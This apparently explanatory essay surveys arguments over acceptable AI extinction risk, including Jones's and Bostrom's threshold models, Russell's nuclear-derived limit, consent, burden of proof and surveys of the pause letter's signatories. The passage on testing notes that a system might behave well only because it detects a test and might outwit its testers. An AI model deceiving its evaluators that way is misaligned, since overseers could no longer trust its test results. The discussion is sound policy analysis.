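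Wealth can divide people in the same way. In a simpler version of the model, the AI adds 10% to everyone's spending for each year it runs, and brings a fixed chance of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile if people value a year of life at less than a certain multiple of their yearly spending. That multiple is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, so it is 5 if the risk is 2%. An average American, who values a year of life at 6 times their yearly spending, should refuse. With γ = 2, someone living on half as much values it at 2.5 times their own spending, and should accept. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble, since they have more to gain from higher living standards.

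The planner's choice still depends on the probability of extinction. With γ = 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to make people 55 times richer. If the risk is 2% a year, the planner should not run it at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

Longtermism can either lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk in Jones's model. If the planner gives more weight to the future, the limit for unlimited wealth with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future people would each live longer. This assumes that the death rate stays at 1% forever unless someone develops the AI now. Anyone who cared about the distant future would surely rather wait a century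 for safer AI, or for ordinary medicine to lower the death rate as much. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for this and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some pause was the best choice in certain cases.

Jones's decision to count extinction as zero is also a value judgement. It implies that the certain death of a tenth of humanity is no worse than a 10% chance that everyone dies, and he notes that many people feel otherwise. Someone who thinks extinction is as bad as the best future is good might count it as −350, which would halve the 7.1% limit to 3.6%.

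### When only people now alive count

Bostrom reached much higher limits in 2026 by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He took their average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years. He supposed that with a superintelligence's help, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Jones's formula then gives a limit of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Building superintelligence at once would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below that limit. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

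Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison critics often make between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive will die if nothing changes.

The 97% figure assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the coming one. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, and he gives less weight to additional or distant years in his later models. According to his tables, if safety research is making no progress, someone who values all years equally should accept even a 95% risk. Someone who values each year 3% less than the one before should accept 20% but refuse 50%.

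Delaying the launch of AI can also make it safer, just as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But in Bostrom's basic model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the expected loss from waiting is also two points. The best delay is only about eight months. With a starting risk of 50% it is more than nine years, and with 5% it is zero.

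The model's estimate of the loss from a short wait is too high because it spreads deaths evenly over time. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the loss from the first year of waiting in the 20% example would be about 0.6 percentage points instead of two, and it would be worth waiting for years rather than months.

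Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, when researchers could test the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that pausing too early might make people less willing to pause again. The Letter's signatories wanted to stop much earlier. This part of the disagreement is about when a pause would work.

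Counting future people would change the calculation far more than adjusting the death rate. If only the living count, a year's delay means losing at most about 62 million lives, and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If eight trillion future people count as well, and the delay does not harm them, a reduction of less than a thousandth of a percentage point is enough. Bostrom says he does not endorse counting only the living overall, and he left the wider view for later work. The narrower argument was not new to him, since *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to his 2014 book, already lists "speed" as what the interests of present people favour.

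The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the Letter, called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, aged 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason to want an early launch because they are more likely to die while waiting. But Häggström fears a catastrophe within a few years, so his objection may depend as much on his forecast as on his values.

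### Russell's one in a hundred million

Stuart Russell bases his limit on the risk society accepts from nuclear power rather than on the benefits of AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, it should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. He adds that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about one in a thousand per year. The lowest limit in Jones's main results, 1.9%, is nearly two million times the higher of Russell's two limits, although it applies to a single decision rather than to each year.

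The standard comes from nuclear engineering, which uses several. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. If core damage roughly means a meltdown, Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter. It is closer to a rule for electronic safety systems, under which a failure is "incredible" if its chance is below one in ten million.

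Under a third rule, a reactor may add no more than 0.1% to the dangers people already face. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes borrowing nuclear limits for AI, describes this as a maximum 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks. *Affirmative safety* warns against reading the figure as the permitted probability of an accident. Applied to the ordinary risk of dying, about 0.8% a year, the rule would allow AI to add a risk of roughly one in 130,000 a year, which is almost 800 times as high as one in 100 million.

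Russell's limit also leaves out benefits, which is its most fundamental difference from the two models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, and the question "How safe is safe enough?" It argues that answering this question requires a balance of risk and benefit that society accepts, and that those who govern AI have largely skipped this discussion. When people set the nuclear limits, the benefit they had in mind was electricity, which they can also get in other ways. They might accept more danger from an AI that could cure ageing.

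On the other hand, a country can recover from a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, yet Russell's limit on extinction risk is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for meltdowns. He tightened a familiar convention rather than weighing expected deaths. His limit makes most sense to someone who thinks that developers can meet it by waiting and that the benefits will still be available then. Someone who thinks AI can never be that safe must decide whether to give up the benefits permanently.

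### Who may accept a risk for everyone

The Letter said that decisions about powerful AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". This objection would still apply if everyone agreed on the probability of harm and on the benefits, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission.

A reader on the forum where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that his surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants and lets a planner decide. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that one can study the choices without saying who should make them. But building superintelligence would expose all eight billion people to the risk, including those who would refuse it. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to have more reason to want superintelligence soon than the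 young and comfortable. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster.

A vote would answer the complaint about unelected leaders, but it would still bind the people who lost. Children could not take part, and a vote in one country would decide for the whole world. Nobody has asked people with fatal illnesses whether they accept a pause, either. Those who treat the two cases differently think that creating a new danger requires consent, while withholding a possible cure does not. Andreessen rejects that distinction when he calls deaths from delay a form of murder, so his disagreement with the Letter's signatories over who may decide is partly the same disagreement over values.

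Who decides also matters because some people stand to gain more than others. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks. A company's leaders may also gain money and fame if they succeed, while everyone shares the danger.

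Russell told NDTV that governments should decide how much risk is acceptable for each type of consequence. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he accused technology companies of gambling with the future of the species. According to Forster's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he believes world leaders must act together to stop them. Andreessen distrusts that kind of authority as well. In the a16z essay, he complained of a "small and isolated coterie" deciding what AI may say and predicted that only a totalitarian world government could enforce a ban.

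### Whether replacement would be a loss

The limits so far all assume that a world without people is worth nothing or less. One of the Letter's four questions was whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "replace us", and its signatories plainly expected readers to answer no. But in 2023 the economist Robin Hanson, among others, questioned whether replacement would be so bad, arguing that people could think of advanced AIs as their descendants.

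If Jones's model includes a value A for a future in which machines outlive humanity, the largest acceptable risk becomes (V1 − V0)/(V1 − A). In the example with unlimited wealth, where V0 is 325 and V1 is 350, the limit is 7.1% if the machine future is worth nothing. If the machine future is half as good as the best human future, the limit doubles to 14.3%. If it is as good as the future people would have had without AI, no risk is too high.

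Some of this disagreement is factual, because it depends on whether the machines would have feelings, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Many people would consider a civilisation of machines that felt nothing no better than an empty planet. But two people who agreed that the machines would be conscious and happy could still disagree, because one might want minds of any kind to flourish while the other might want human beings in particular to continue, including their own children.

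How machines might replace humanity matters too. People might slowly have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines, or machines might kill everyone in a week. Even someone who welcomed artificial descendants could regard the killing as the worst crime in history.

Counting only people now alive, as Bostrom does, justifies very high risks for the sake of longer lives, but it gives no weight to machines that do not yet exist, so being killed and replaced by them is purely a loss. Someone who counts all future minds equally might refuse a far smaller risk of an empty universe and yet accept replacement. Andreessen could not find consolation in being replaced by machines either, because he thinks a machine is no more alive than a toaster.

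## How much proof is needed, and who must supply it

Charles Jones, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell all proposed limits on acceptable risk, but applying such a limit requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. Many people on both sides in 2023 doubted that anyone could give a sound estimate, and much of their argument was about what to do without one.

When neither side has good evidence, people need a *burden of proof*, a rule about which side must supply the evidence and therefore loses if it can't. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, and if it fails, the defendant goes free even if the jury suspects them. A company with a new drug must show that the drug is safe, and if the company fails, the drug stays off the market even if it would have harmed nobody.

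### Two arguments from ignorance

Supporters of the Letter often argued like this:

1. Nobody can show that machines smarter than people will be safe.
2. If they are unsafe, they could kill everyone, and nobody could put that right.
3. So companies should not build them until somebody can show that they are safe.

Yoshua Bengio told The Hub that he did not know how soon such machines would arrive, then asked, "but can we take a chance?" In the same series, Max Tegmark complained about people who admit they have no idea how the systems work, or when superhuman ones will arrive, but are still sure there is nothing to worry about. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that it might be mistaken in expecting human-level AI soon, but said the implications would be profound if it was right.

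Their critics argued from ignorance too:

1. Nobody has produced good evidence that AI could cause human extinction.
2. AI does a great deal of good, and alarm about extinction puts some of that good at risk.
3. So developers should carry on, and governments should deal with the problems they can observe.

Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers a week after the Statement, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. As in his criticism of the Letter, he pointed to the good AI was already doing. He also thought regulators who worried about AI launching nuclear weapons by itself would have less time for privacy, transparency and competition law. In a later letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he added that companies had used such fears to press for heavy regulation of competitors, including those that release their models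 openly. Melanie Mitchell told Rudyard Griffiths that human extinction was such an extreme scenario that people had to be very careful about putting it forward.

The first premises of both arguments can be true. To reach a conclusion, each side must also judge whether it is worse to restrict a safe technology or to allow a dangerous one. Tegmark and Bengio assumed that allowing a dangerous one is far worse. Ng and Mitchell assumed that false alarms do enough harm to justify demanding evidence before anyone raises one.

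How much proof to require depends partly on how to weigh a lost cure against a small chance of extinction, which is a question of values, and partly on whether people could notice and correct a mistake in time, which is a question of fact. Yann LeCun expected engineers to find faults while their machines were still weak, so he thought it was safe to wait for evidence. Max Tegmark thought the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover, in which case conclusive evidence would come too late to act on.

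One reader of Steven Byrnes's analysis, *Munk AI debate*, thought the optimists had a much heavier burden of proof because even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Another reader had objected that such reasoning comes close to "Pascal's Mugging", in which an enormous stake makes a tiny and unsupported probability decisive. By the same logic, the second reader wrote, someone who suspected that unimaginable suffering was already happening might conclude that AI should wipe out complex life and start again.

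The argument from caution can also count against a pause. Someone could demand proof that a pause is safe, and nobody can show that humanity will get through the next pandemic without more advanced AI. Caution favours the pause only if the danger from AI is more likely, or harder to reverse, than the dangers AI might prevent.

As evidence, Ng cited a website that collects old panics about technology, including fears that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. False alarms are clearly common, but one participant in the discussion under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* answered that the fear of nuclear war was not unfounded, and that some harms of technology, such as climate change, are only now becoming apparent. The list also could not include a correct warning of extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it.

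### What could meet the Letter's standards

The Future of Life Institute's letter put the burden of proof on developers. It required that "we are confident" a system's effects will be good and its risks manageable, with greater confidence for systems with larger potential effects. It also required shared protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Confidence in positive effects is a demanding standard. For a successor to GPT-4, somebody would have to forecast its effects on jobs, elections and schools, and then show that they would be good overall. Nobody could have shown that for the printing press in 1450. The signatories also did not explain who "we" were, so a laboratory could have met the standard by declaring itself confident.

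"Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where prosecutors must meet that standard because many people think it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. Jurors apply it to past events, whereas developers would have to apply it to what a machine will do in untested situations.

Developers could supply little of the required proof through ordinary testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand, and about 300 million to show a rate below one in 100 million, the looser of the figures Russell proposed for extinction. The tests must also resemble real use, and a machine that behaved well only because it detected a test would pass them all. To remove reasonable doubt about a system that could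 outwit its testers, developers would need to understand why it behaves as it does or limit what it can physically reach.

The Letter's footnote on legal precedent supports a weaker standard. It quotes a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A person can doubt that a system is safe and still consider the risk reasonable, as most people do with cars.

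Tegmark's favourite precedent was drug regulation. He told Griffiths that drug companies must first persuade experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is safe, and that governments created such agencies after companies had promised to regulate themselves and then killed a lot of people. The drug industry shows that companies can carry the burden of proof and still thrive. But the FDA approves drugs with serious known side effects if the benefits are large enough, and it relies on trials in which a bad drug harms some volunteers before it can reach the public. If Tegmark is right that there might be no second chance after a first failure, nobody could run such a trial on a superintelligence.

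The Institute's own example was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Scientists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference they prohibited certain experiments and designed rules under which others could go ahead, without proving that the whole field would have positive effects. AI developers could sort training runs in the same way if they could tell in advance which ones were dangerous.

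### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first posted on his blog that March, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) put the burden of proof on those who feared AI. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring when it was new. It enabled the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He concluded that "radical agnosticism" was the right response to predictions of extinction, because nobody can foresee such futures and every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thought that arguing about the subject for a long time makes people too gloomy, since destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together.

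He anticipated the reply that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that there is no "ongoing stasis" option. Americans had lived for decades without radical technological change, he argued, and that period was ending whatever they did about AI. If they held back, they would face upheaval anyway and might get nothing in return, while China might build the technology instead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", although he supported alignment research and had funded some.

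In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accused Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution (MR), of moving from "we have literally no idea" to "it'll be fine". Alexander could find only three ways to make sense of Cowen's argument, and he rejected them all. He put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33%.

On one view, very few things have threatened to kill everyone, so people should assume a very low probability until somebody gives them a strong reason to raise it. Alexander answered that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would conclude it was harmless just because nobody had experience of such a thing. He added that the probability one infers from past experience depends on what one counts. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, which suggests a probability near 0%. But about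 a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a probability near 100%.

Another reading is that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander replied that anybody can lower that figure by thinking up more outcomes, and that listing outcomes together does not make them equally likely.

The last reading is that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. He compared this with what some doctors said early in the coronavirus pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

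Alexander also said that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule works badly for statements people understand, for the same reason that his opponent could not count outcomes. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will end disease" and "AI will change very little" cannot each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Anyone who knows what the words mean has some information and must use it. Alexander did not rely on the rule for his own 33%, but he did not give his reasons for that figure in his post either.

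He also said little about stasis, the part of Cowen's case that depends least on probabilities. If every option is radically uncertain, uncertainty alone favours neither pausing nor going ahead. Even if stasis is impossible, people can still choose how to proceed. Cowen favoured going ahead because he believed that the good would "considerably outweigh the bad", the kind of long-range prediction he said nobody could make. A comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* points out that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Ignorance about a technology's distant effects therefore doesn't answer a technical argument about how it fails.

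In May, Tyler Cowen told EconTalk's presenter, Russ Roberts, that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain (*Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). His complaint about freedom is a value judgment. Someone who considers a more powerful state a grave harm has good reason to demand more evidence before accepting one, even if they are no more confident than Alexander about what AI will do.

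### Whether anyone can estimate p(doom)

Some critics accepted neither argument from ignorance. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI killing everyone. They supported the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against serious dangers before they have proof of them. But they thought a global priority had to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories of the Statement believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand them over to governments. They suspected that most signatories instead thought the danger would require an unpredictable scientific breakthrough,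 in which case harms already under way should come first.

The argument assumes that a distant danger is less urgent. Bengio disagreed because he thought society might need decades to prepare. If it takes twenty years to make AI safe, a catastrophe twenty years away is urgent now. The three critics could answer that nobody knows how to prepare for a machine that hasn't been designed yet, and that rules for present systems are the best available practice.

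Narayanan returned to the subject with Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they consider how a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed, but there is no record of similar extinctions from which to estimate the risk from AI. For asteroids, astronomers can add theory to the record. They use the number of small impacts to work out how often large ones happen, and calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor found no comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

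They cited as evidence a long forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but a quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Among people with excellent records on other questions, the median was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very rare events, so it does not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, so the two forecasters' average scores hardly differ. Under a common scoring rule, it would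 take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

That figure assumes that the two people forecast different events, so their luck is independent. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck cancels out, and the requirement falls to about 100,000 forecasts by a rough calculation. That is still far more than anyone could make on questions of this kind.

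Narayanan and Kapoor based their conclusion about policy partly on the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this principle, only those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject limits on AI development, which they thought would probably increase the risk.

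A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would make it worse, and that governments should also ask whether a policy would be good enough if the risk were high. People who fear extinction could also apply the political principle to companies. A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone to danger because of its own controversial belief that the machine will be safe, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Whether the government or the company needs the stronger justification depends on whether one thinks the government's restriction is worse than the risk the company takes.

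*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical probabilities as a way to communicate. It argues that people understand words such as "negligible" very differently, and that a changing estimate can carry information. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate reached 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while one news site was still publishing a headline that Russia would not invade. The record is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works for geopolitics.

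The post's invented example makes a better case for stating risks as numbers than its writer may have intended. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack carried out with AI, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 by itself, so the current estimate should be at least ten times as high. Someone who had only called the risk "very unlikely" would not have noticed the mistake.

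Both sides also used aliens as an analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether readers would believe a forecast of an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, and expected them to ask for evidence. In *Munk AI debate*, astronomers watch a fleet of spaceships draw closer each year. Byrnes thought it obvious that the fleet might wipe people out, even though no tested mathematical model could give the probability. He believed that Mitchell was demanding such a model for AI. All of them could agree about both examples, but they disagreed about the evidence for AI risk, specifically whether the systems of 2023 were more like the approaching ships or the unsupported forecast.

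### What a researcher should say on air

An AI researcher who is asked for a p(doom) may have read the relevant research and still be unsure. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether someone in that position can answer without making a value judgement. The difficulty, known as inductive risk, is that accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one can both do harm.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By this argument, a researcher who says "AI will not kill us" in a broadcast interview has judged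 the evidence good enough for listeners to rely on, given the consequences if the claim is wrong. Two researchers with the same doubts could give opposite answers because one fears false reassurance and the other fears panic, and their audience would think they disagreed about the facts.

Richard Jeffrey answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others, without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis themselves. He pointed out that they cannot know every use of a result, and how sure people should be depends on the use. They should be surer that a polio vaccine contains no live virus if it is meant for children than if it is meant for animals. On his view, a researcher would tell the presenter "about 3% by 2100" and let legislators decide whether that justifies a pause. The threshold formula divides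 the work similarly, with the researcher supplying p and the public deciding how to value what a pause would sacrifice and what it might save.

Rudner had foreseen this reply. He thought a scientist who settles on 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey was right about a person's private opinion, but the presenter wants a figure that viewers can use. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 10%, the researcher has to choose what to announce, and the harm of misleading people in either direction becomes relevant again.

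Heather Douglas defended and extended Rudner's view in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists face such choices long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat livers showed cancer, and their decisions affected later estimates of the danger to people. The researcher on air has made similar choices about whether a permanent loss of control counts as doom, or whether AI resembles an invention or a rival species. Narayanan and Kapoor describe another choice, which arises because one scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has reason to report the high end of their range.

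In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values can help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough but must never take the place of evidence. Her researcher could say, "I can't rule out 10%, and with so much at stake I won't call it negligible." But the researcher could not raise an estimate from 1% to 10% to get viewers to support a pause, or lower it to keep them calm.

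### Asking for evidence and consent separately

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short successor to the Letter. The text, given in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". A signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and prominent politicians of the left and right.

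The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted confidence that AI would be safe and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide, but they did not separate the two demands. The 2025 text treats them as separate conditions, and its ban would stay unless both were met. The public could therefore refuse a superintelligence that every scientist agreed was safe, for instance because people did not want machines to take over their work. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had asked in their criticism of the 2023 extinction-risk statement whether a majority in any democracy wanted such systems created, so people who doubted that extinction was urgent could still support the condition about public consent.

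Under the new text, the ban continues if scientists remain as divided as the four speakers at the Munk Debate. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the same division would count against restricting AI, because reasonable people could reject the grounds for the restrictions. Both sides could agree completely about the state of expert opinion and still disagree about which policy should apply by default.

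The scientific condition still depends on values, because it requires agreement that development will be safe without specifying how safe. A scientist who puts the risk at 0.1% might honestly call development safe or unsafe, depending on whether they think that risk is low enough to accept when eight billion lives are at stake, as Rudner would have predicted. The signatories could partly avoid this by naming a maximum probability, but then they would need the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can provide.

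Public support may in turn depend on the science. In a comment under plex's forum post of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a reader quoted a poll in which 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or something close to that. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Many of the 64% might consent if scientists agreed that it was safe, but others might find a further reason to refuse. The poll cannot show how many would still refuse, because it combines proof and permission in one answer.

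## Whether people's probabilities matched their policies

Several surveys asked people separately how likely an AI catastrophe was and what anyone should do about it. Applying the separation test to their answers can show how often people who agreed about the odds wanted different policies, and how often people who disagreed about the odds wanted the same ones.

### Prominent people and what they signed

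The best-known estimates differed widely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about AI several times in 2023, cited figures that Scott Alexander had collected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, above 90%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes Yann LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, but cites a 2023 post by LeCun under the label "P(doom) < 1%", which is a very different claim.

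These figures don't show what each person wanted done. The table below lists eight people who commented on the danger and on either the Letter or a similar limit on AI development. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed two of them that April for *Why They're Worried*: James Koppel, who trains software engineers, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University.

| Person | View of the risk in 2023 | Position on the Letter, the Statement or a pause | Reason given |
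|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Superhuman AI might be a few years or a few decades away | Signed both | Too much is at stake to take a chance |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI is an existential risk | Signed the Statement but not the Letter | China would carry on, and nobody could easily check |
| Steven Byrnes | More than 10% chance of extinction within fifty years | Weakly opposed a ban on large training runs | None in his analysis of the Munk Debate |
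| James Koppel | Existential risk is his main worry about AI | Signed the Letter | Even a 1% chance of extinction is too high |
| Moshe Vardi | Would not say whether doomsday was coming | Signed the Letter | AI is too important to leave to the free market |
| Yann LeCun | "Negligible" | Did not sign the Statement and opposed a pause | Engineers will make AI safe as they build it |
| Andrew Ng | Could not see any meaningful risk of extinction | Called the moratorium "a terrible idea" | AI does a great deal of good |
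| Timnit Gebru | Called the digital minds in the Letter "imaginary" | Co-wrote a reply criticising the Letter | Companies already harm people with existing systems |

For most people in the table, beliefs and policies match. LeCun and Ng saw little danger and opposed a pause, while Bengio and Koppel were very worried and signed a letter asking for one. Hinton was also worried but did not sign. He doubted that a pause would work, so his decision is not evidence of a difference in values. Byrnes might have had the same doubt or a different one.

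Sam Altman also signed the Statement but not the Letter, and Elon Musk signed the Letter, but their signatures do not show their reasons. Altman might have shared Hinton's doubts, or he might have put a high value on the benefits of AI or on OpenAI's lead over its rivals.

Koppel is the only person in the table who stated a threshold. Arguments over whether the risk is 2% or 50% should make no difference to him.

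These eight people are not a representative sample. They all explained their views in public or to an interviewer, and people whose policies match their beliefs may be more willing to do that.

### Why 37 signatories signed the Letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students writing for a course, wanted to know whether signatories believed the Letter's claims. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received contributions from 37 people. They spoke to 21 of them in person, and the others answered questionnaires.

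Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one, and he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Vardi disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

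They signed because they hoped the Letter would have other effects. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who did like the idea of a pause, thought it would help companies justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get the attention of regulators, who he thought would make more difference than a thousand signatures. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names at the top would attract publicity.

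Many of these signatories were not mainly worried about existential risk either. They talked about convincing falsehoods, phishing emails, cloned voices, people who grow attached to chatbots, and job losses. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who spend hours a day looking at disturbing material. Several feared that a few companies were becoming too powerful. Gebru and her co-authors had made much the same complaints in their reply to the Letter. So people with similar worries about existing AI ended up on opposite sides, partly because some thought the Letter would help and others thought it would spread hype.

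Two signatories, Vardi and Koppel, had very different concerns. Koppel worried most about extinction and said he would do a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger" and was worried about polarisation, fraud and unemployment. Although he did not predict a catastrophe, he was one of three contributors who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, a far stricter policy than a six-month pause.

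The study does not show that these people thought extinction unlikely, because its questionnaires covered whether human-level AI would arrive within a lifetime and whether a moratorium was necessary, but not the probability of extinction. A signatory who talked mostly about misinformation might still have put that probability at 10%, and Vardi expressly left the question open.

Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, which would make reservations look more common than they were. The Future of Life Institute had approached many of the earliest signatories personally, so their reasons may differ from those of the tens of thousands who signed online later. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, although the interviewees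 read and approved the passages about them.

Even so, 37 cases are enough to show that signing the Letter is not good evidence that someone had a high p(doom), or even that they wanted a pause.

### Americans on a pause

Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,444 American adults for Rethink Priorities three weeks after the date on the Letter. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, they estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. The pollster YouGov had found 58% to 61% support, using questions that gave less space to the opposing side.

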